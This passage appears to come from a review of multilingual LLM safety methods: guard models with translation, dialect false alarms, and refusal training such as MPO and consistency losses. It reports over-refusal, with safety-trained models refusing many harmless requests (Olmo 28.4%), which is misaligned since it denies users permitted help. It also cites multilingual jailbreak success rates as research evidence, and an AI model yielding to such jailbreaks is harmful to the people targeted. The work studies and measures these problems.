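Language models used as translators sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, which is partly why Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate. *Translate, then Detect* found that training a language model specifically for translation reduced refusals but could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages. If the translator refuses, the guard has no translation to classify, and the operator must decide what to do with the message.

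Translation also adds a delay, because a second model has to process each message before the guard does. The delay matters most for replies, which chatbots usually display word by word. Most guards check only finished replies, so the user either waits or sees the text before the check. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by checking each token as it appears, with a modest loss of accuracy. This method would be hard to combine with translation, because translations of partial sentences are often unreliable.

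Normalising dialect, for example by rewriting African American Language in standard English, could help speakers by removing the features that lead some filters to flag it wrongly. It could also hurt them if the translator keeps a word that a group uses affectionately about itself but drops the signs that the use is friendly. Even without translation, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the harmless English sentences with reclaimed slurs in the October test.

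An operator could screen both the original message and its translation, and act if either check flags it. This would catch more harmful messages but also raise more false alarms.

### How small error rates affect many people

Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, so a low false-alarm rate can still affect many people. Suppose that speakers of a standard variety and speakers of a dialect each send a million messages a day, and that 1,000 of each million are harmful. The guard catches 90% of the harmful messages in both groups. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in the standard variety and 2% in the dialect:

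| | Standard variety | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| F1 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The extra percentage point means 9,990 more harmless dialect messages are flagged every day, but it lowers the test score by less than half a point. If each message within a variety had the same independent chance of a false alarm, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a month would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in the standard variety and 64% in the dialect.

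Raising the guard's threshold for the dialect would also let through more abuse of its speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to human reviewers who speak them. With over 20,000 dialect messages flagged a day, that would take a lot of reviewers unless a second check reduced the number of messages they had to read.

Operators may not notice the difference. By the paper's calculation, about 200 cases per language are enough to detect a language with a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. Reliably distinguishing a 2% error rate from 1% would take around 2,300 harmless messages in each variety, more than twice as many as the paper had in any language.

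## Training models to refuse consistently across languages and cultures

Besides adding a guard model, which leaves the chat model unchanged, developers can train the chat model itself to refuse more consistently. They can use safety examples in many languages or extend the model's English refusals to other languages. Both approaches greatly reduce harmful answers in tests on small open models. But few of these tests check whether the models also refuse harmless requests more often, and English examples can't teach a model about harms they don't cover.

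### Safety examples in many languages

The simplest remedy is to translate existing safety examples. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed a version called Self-Defence, in which a model translates English examples into other languages and developers then train it on the translations. The examples include ordinary questions with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

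Neuwinger and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They expanded 2,000 harmful English requests into harmful and harmless versions in 44 languages, then trained several small models in two steps. The models first imitated refusals of the harmful versions and helpful answers to the harmless ones, mixed with general examples. The next step was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. These are averages over the languages tested:

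| Model | Stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| | After imitation | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| | After DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| | After imitation | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| | After DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
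| | After imitation | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| | After DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

All three models became much safer, but imitation alone also made them refuse more harmless requests. DPO reversed this in Apertus and nearly did so in Llama, while Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. The models' maths scores also fell by between 7 and 16 points. Neuwinger and colleagues think the quality of their general examples may be the cause.

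The safety gains may be smaller elsewhere. The training and test requests came from different collections, but the same process translated both. On two outside tests of harmful or toxic output, where the models already did fairly well, the changes were small. Llama's rate of such output fell from 0.8% to 0.5% on one and rose from 4.4% to 6.1% on the other. On an outside test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, though a model judge classified about 20% of the test's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful.

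Training a model on poor examples of refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to train three small open models to refuse as OpenAI's o1-mini does, using its replies to about 28,000 multilingual prompts. According to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, training on the unfiltered replies raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of o1-mini's refusals were ambiguous. Filtering out the ambiguous refusals reduced this effect.

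It's also hard to tell how much a model learned from new examples and how much it already knew. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a refusal dataset in 12 European languages and a way to separate the two. The researchers disabled the models' existing refusals before training by removing their refusal direction. Neuwinger and colleagues cite the work as evidence that refusal training in English alone carries over unevenly to other languages.

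### Matching the gap between safe and harmful answers

Preference training such as DPO is sensitive to mistakes in machine-translated examples. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to reduce this problem by using the model's own behaviour in English as the target. They took a safe and a harmful answer to the same request and measured how likely the model was to produce each. The difference is the reward gap:

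gap = (log-probability of safe answer / its length) − (log-probability of harmful answer / its length)

Length is measured in tokens. A wider gap means a stronger preference for the safe answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 and 0.05 in two low-resource languages.

MPO, which stands for multilingual reward gap optimisation, trains the model to minimise this loss:

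loss = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The English gap comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The scaling factor β was 1 or 1.5, depending on the model. In the second term, h is the model's activation at the end of an English prompt, and h₀ is the same activation before training, so this term discourages changes to how the model handles English.

Suppose the gap is 1.5 in English and 0.2 in another language, and β is 1. The first term is then (0.2 − 1.5)², or 1.69. If training widens the gap in the other language to 1.0, the term falls to 0.25.

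The training set had only 100 English requests with paired answers, plus Google translations into six languages. On MultiJail, Llama's average attack success rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0% with MPO, compared with 14.7% for DPO on the same data. The difference was largest in the two low-resource languages, where the average rate fell from 43.7% to 11.6% with MPO but only to 30.0% with DPO. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%.

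These rates count irrelevant replies as successful attacks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models learning to refuse requests that they previously gave irrelevant replies to, which is useful but doesn't reduce harm.

General abilities barely declined. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test went from 45.4% to 44.7%, and its multilingual maths score rose. The term that protects English seems to help preserve these abilities. Without it, the model's attack success rate was slightly lower (4.9%), but its average conversation score fell from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

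MPO depends on a good target language to copy. When Zhao and colleagues used a low-resource language as the target instead of English, Llama's average attack success rate rose to 58.2% with one language and 44.5% with another. The first also raised the rate in English from 14.6% to 35.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese was a better target than English.

The squared difference also penalises gaps larger than the target, so MPO would weaken refusals in a language where the model prefers safe answers more strongly than in English. English is therefore a poor reference language for models such as Grok and Llama 3.3 70B, which have failed most often in English in some tests.

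### English requests with refusals in other languages

Another method keeps the request in English and changes only the language of the refusal. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, first tested whether the language of the request or of the reply matters more. When both were in a low-resource language, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 18.8% of requests. The rate was 13.0% when only the reply was in that language and 2.9% when only the request was.

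The researchers conclude that the main weakness is a lack of training to refuse in low-resource languages, not a failure to recognise harm. This fits the activation studies that found models recognised harmful requests but did not refuse them. But the prompts that asked for an English reply did so in English, and those few English words may themselves have made a refusal more likely.

The team built the training data from 50 harmful English requests. They paired each request with an English instruction to answer in one of ten languages and a stock refusal in that language. Repeating this for every language gave 500 examples without translating the requests.

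Training Llama 3 8B on English requests cut its attack success rate on MultiJail, whose requests are in other languages, from 10.9% to 0.2%. Training on translated requests cut it almost as much, to 1.1%, but lowered accuracy on a multilingual exam from 47.0% to 25.2%, compared with 44.2% after training on English requests. In a DeepSeek model of similar size, the two methods had nearly equal exam accuracy (30.0% and 30.6%, down from 31.6%), so the advantage of English requests may depend on the model.

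Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on English requests disturbs the model less because it draws on refusals the model already has. As evidence, they found that a training step on an English request changed the directions of the model's weights less than a step on a translated request.

But every training example ended in a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse anything that comes with an instruction to answer in a certain language, even a harmless request for a recipe in Thai. The exam scores don't rule this out, since a model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still refuse too many ordinary requests.

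### Making translations alike inside the model

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, trained models to process a prompt and its translations similarly. Their method needs safe and harmful answers only in English, plus translations of the prompts into the other languages.

For each prompt, they take the activation at the last token in every language, pass it through a small trainable layer and scale it to a length of one. The results are arrows, one per language, which become the columns of a matrix. The matrix has a set of singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. If all the arrows lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The consistency loss rewards this:

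consistency loss = −log[e^(σ₁/τ) / (e^(σ₁/τ) + e^(σ₂/τ) + …)]

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. With two languages and τ = 1, arrows at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1, which give a loss of 0.69. If the arrows point the same way, the values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss is 0.22. Training minimises the usual DPO loss on the English answers plus a multiple of this loss, so safer behaviour in English should carry over to the other languages.

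In Qwen2.5-7B, DPO in English alone raised the average share of safe replies across ten languages from 59.6% to 66.4%. Adding the consistency loss raised it to 95.9%, and no language was below 91%. In five languages missing from the training data, DPO alone lowered the attack success rate on MultiJail from 8.1% to 3.6%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 0.5%.

The share of safe replies is hard to interpret. Bu and colleagues also trained Qwen with MPO, and only 4.4% of that model's replies in one low-resource language counted as safe. Yet the same model gave harmful answers to just 0.3% of MultiJail requests in that language. The two tests use different requests, but a gap this large suggests that many of the replies counted as unsafe in the first test were deflections.

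The method lowered Qwen's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 55.2% to 52.7% but raised Gemma 2 9B's from 49.3% to 54.6%. English scores barely changed. Applying the loss to a middle layer instead of the last preserved more of Qwen's knowledge in other languages but made the model somewhat less safe. The consistency loss does not separate harmless prompts from harmful ones, so the method should be checked for over-refusal.

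### Editing a few weights

Some researchers edit a small part of the model directly instead of retraining it. Liang and colleagues proposed one such method, Sparse Weight Editing, in 2026. They identify the few weights that matter most for safety in a high-resource language. They then use a formula to calculate a linear transformation that moves the activations for harmful prompts in low-resource languages to the region where the model normally refuses.

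*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that this reduced attack success rates in tests on eight languages and two model families, with negligible effect on general reasoning. The review also describes Soteria, a 2025 method that looks for the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most responsible for harmful output in each language and adjusts only those. Soteria greatly reduced harmful output while preserving language quality.

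Edits like these require few resources, but a model that keeps its reasoning and fluency may still refuse harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues calibrated an activation classifier for low-resource languages. It doesn't change any weights, and they did test it on harmless prompts.

### Comparing the remedies

The three methods that carry over English behaviour have all been through MultiJail, and each team also gave its models a multiple-choice test of knowledge in several languages. The figures are averages before and after training:

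| Method | Model | Attack success rate | Multilingual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% → 6.0% | 45.4% → 44.7% |
| MPO | Gemma 2 9B | 11.0% → 6.8% | 56.0% → 55.9% |
| English as Defense Proxy | Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.2% | 47.0% → 44.2% |
| English as Defense Proxy | DeepSeek 7B | 22.4% → 0.9% | 31.6% → 30.6% |
| Consistency loss | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% → 0.6% | 55.2% → 52.7% |
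| Consistency loss | Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% → 0.3% | 49.3% → 54.6% |

The table doesn't show which method is best, because two teams measured different starting rates for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. Even on the six languages both tested, Zhao and colleagues measured 11.0% before training and Bu and colleagues measured 4.5%, probably because Zhao's team counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks.

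These models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Larger models may respond differently, and some have little room to improve on MultiJail.

None of the figures in the table measures refusals of harmless requests, and the results of Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that this omission matters a great deal. After imitation, Olmo answered only 4.3% of harmful requests and still scored 60.6% on a standard English knowledge test, down from 67.1%. But it had also begun to refuse 28.4% of harmless requests, which neither of those measures would show.

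### Harms that English examples leave out

A model that copies its English behaviour perfectly in other languages will still miss harms that its English safety training never covered. Banerjee and colleagues built a cultural-harm dataset to cover some of them. For each of 11 cultures, they listed sensitive subjects and had a model without safety training write questions about them. They kept the questions that GPT-4 judged harmful and that an automatic filter scored as toxic. Seven undergraduates per culture then voted on each question, and about 5,640 questions remained.

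One of the local questions assumes that Arab xenophobia prevents people from accepting new technology. A good answer would challenge that assumption. Because of the toxicity filter, the set probably contains few questions that express a prejudice politely.

The team also collected preferences between answers from annotators of different cultures and used them to train models. They report that harmful output from Mistral 7B fell from 72.0% to 3.1%. The 72.0% may come from the local questions. It can't be the model's average on the questions asked about every culture, because the model gave harmful answers to those 17.7% of the time as single questions and 31.7% of the time in longer conversations.

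A fall this steep could mean that Mistral learned what each culture finds offensive, or that it learned to refuse any critical question about a named culture. Researchers would need to test it on harmless questions matched to the offensive ones to tell the difference. Without that test, the training could stop people from getting answers about corruption or discrimination in their own country.

Ordinary safety training can also include local names. Neuwinger and colleagues included almost 100,000 prompts with local groups, events and institutions in their collection. They argue that harms involving these depend on how much a model knows about a place, and that transferring refusals from English can't provide this knowledge. Their main training results come from combining these prompts with translated ones, so the effect of the local prompts alone isn't clear.

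### One policy or local norms

Developers also have to decide whether a model should follow the same rules everywhere. Zhao and colleagues think it should. They describe safety guidelines as universal principles that users in all regions must follow, and point to the policies of OpenAI and Meta. On this view, it is fair to copy English refusals into other languages because their speakers then get the same protection. A single policy is also easier to test, and it leaves no language with weaker rules for attackers to exploit.

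The case for local norms is that people disagree about what is harmful, and the standards of the developer's country shouldn't apply to everyone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety concepts vary between countries and cultures. Banerjee and colleagues consider it a harm in itself when a model misrepresents a community's values. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* calls for African language communities to help define safety standards, instead of receiving translated ones.

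Some of this disagreement is about knowledge rather than norms. A model has to learn that "banana" can be an insult, but it can then apply the same rule against insults everywhere. The harder cases are requests that two societies would want a model to answer differently, such as requests to criticize Thailand's royal family. A local policy might help a government silence its critics, while a universal one might go against what most people in the country want.

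Language is a poor guide to which norms apply. Banerjee and colleagues use it as a stand-in for culture, but Arabic and Spanish are each spoken in some 20 countries, and an Arabic speaker may live in Sweden. A majority vote among seven students can also hide disagreements within a culture. Consistency training has the opposite problem. It rewards the model for treating a prompt the same way in every language, even where the answer should depend on local law.

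A developer could combine the two approaches by applying one policy to severe harms, such as help with weapons, and consulting local people about contested subjects. Even Zhao and colleagues treat respect for different cultural norms as a separate, harder task for future work.

### More text in a language

If the problem starts with unbalanced pretraining, developers could add more text in neglected languages. The literature review describes weak pretraining coverage as the main obstacle to carrying refusals over to other languages. It cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly helped languages that were already well represented in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues had similar trouble with Qwen2.5, which often gave irrelevant replies in two low-resource languages and remained less safe in those languages than the other models after MPO.

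But extra text doesn't teach a model to refuse. The review also cites Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who taught new languages to safety-trained models. The models became less safe even when the new examples were harmless. Anyone who adapts an open model to a new language therefore needs to retest its refusals and probably add safety examples.

Translation weakened Apertus's refusals despite its broad pretraining. When Neuwinger and colleagues applied their safety training to the pretrained 8B model, before any other post-training, it answered only 1.5% of the harmful requests, almost the same as the 1.4% when they started from the finished chat model. Developers may therefore be able to add multilingual safety examples early instead of repairing the model later.

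More text and more safety examples probably work best together, but these studies don't measure how much each contributes. Researchers could isolate the effect of more text by pretraining two copies of a model, one with extra text in a given language, and then giving both the same safety training.

The quality of post-training data can matter more than the amount. In a study of Hindi that the review describes, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Zhao and colleagues found diminishing returns from larger datasets, and some of the methods they compared with MPO made models less safe when the dataset was too large.

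### Which languages the remedies have reached

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. The remedies it describes include guard models for South-East Asian languages, preference training for Hindi and Singlish, and a Tibetan dataset that covers every stage from pretraining to safety training. For African languages, it found mostly tests that measure the problem, and few of those. The review concludes that remedies for these languages are poorly validated and predicts only marginal gains until models are pretrained on more text in them.

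The methods that carry English behaviour over to other languages have a similar gap. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language in the training data for MPO, English as Defense Proxy and the consistency loss. The review covered only studies published in English, so it may have missed local work.
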